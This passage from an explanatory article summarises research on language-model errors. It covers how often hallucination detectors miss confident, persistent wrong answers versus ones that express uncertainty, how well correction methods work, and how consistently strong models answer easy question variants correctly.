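| Expressed uncertainty | 2% (missed 22.9%) | 32% (missed 30.8%) |
| Persistent | 36% (missed 34.2%) | 4% (missed 50.4%) |

Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers. This drop overstates the improvement, because an error no longer counted as persistent if the model gave that answer to even one version of the question. It may have stated a falsehood firmly in every other version. A reader who allows "I don't know" would therefore do well to ask in several wordings and treat even one such answer as a warning.

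It is unclear how strongly an admission of ignorance suggests that the model's first answer was wrong, because the researchers sorted only questions that a model had first got wrong. If the models admitted ignorance just as often on questions they had got right, the table would look the same, but the admission would not be evidence of an error.

The detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained, where a model kept giving a wrong answer even though it could have declined. Without the instruction, the detectors had missed persistent and recoverable errors about equally often, so persistence alone did not make an error harder to detect. The 50.4% is a rough average over seven detectors whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

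Detectors based on verbal signals, such as stated confidence, were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding persistent errors, which contain no words of doubt. Detectors that used the model's internal activity found more of the persistent errors, as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, but most chatbot users have no access to that activity.

Persistent errors were also hard to correct. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they dealt with, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. Hazel Kim and colleagues suggest that the success of these methods depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

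The study covers two small models and short factual questions, so its percentages may not hold for the chatbots most people use. It does show that an overall detection score can mislead, because a detector can score well by flagging answers that already admit doubt, which a reader could have spotted without help. Of 91 earlier papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When the researchers surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

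### Right once or right every time

Right answers can also depend on a question's wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) calls a model's grasp of a question reliable if the model answers every rephrasing correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. An ordinary test includes only one wording of each question, so brittle and reliable right answers get the same score.

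*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently the strongest models answer correctly. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

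Separate, occasional slips would produce a fall of roughly this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also got at least one right answer in every family within four tries, so they could handle each type of task at least sometimes. Asking again should expose many slips of this kind, because the next answer will probably be different.

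Before writing the variants, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. If a model misjudges a picture in the same way each time, asking again will produce the same wrong count of coffee mugs.
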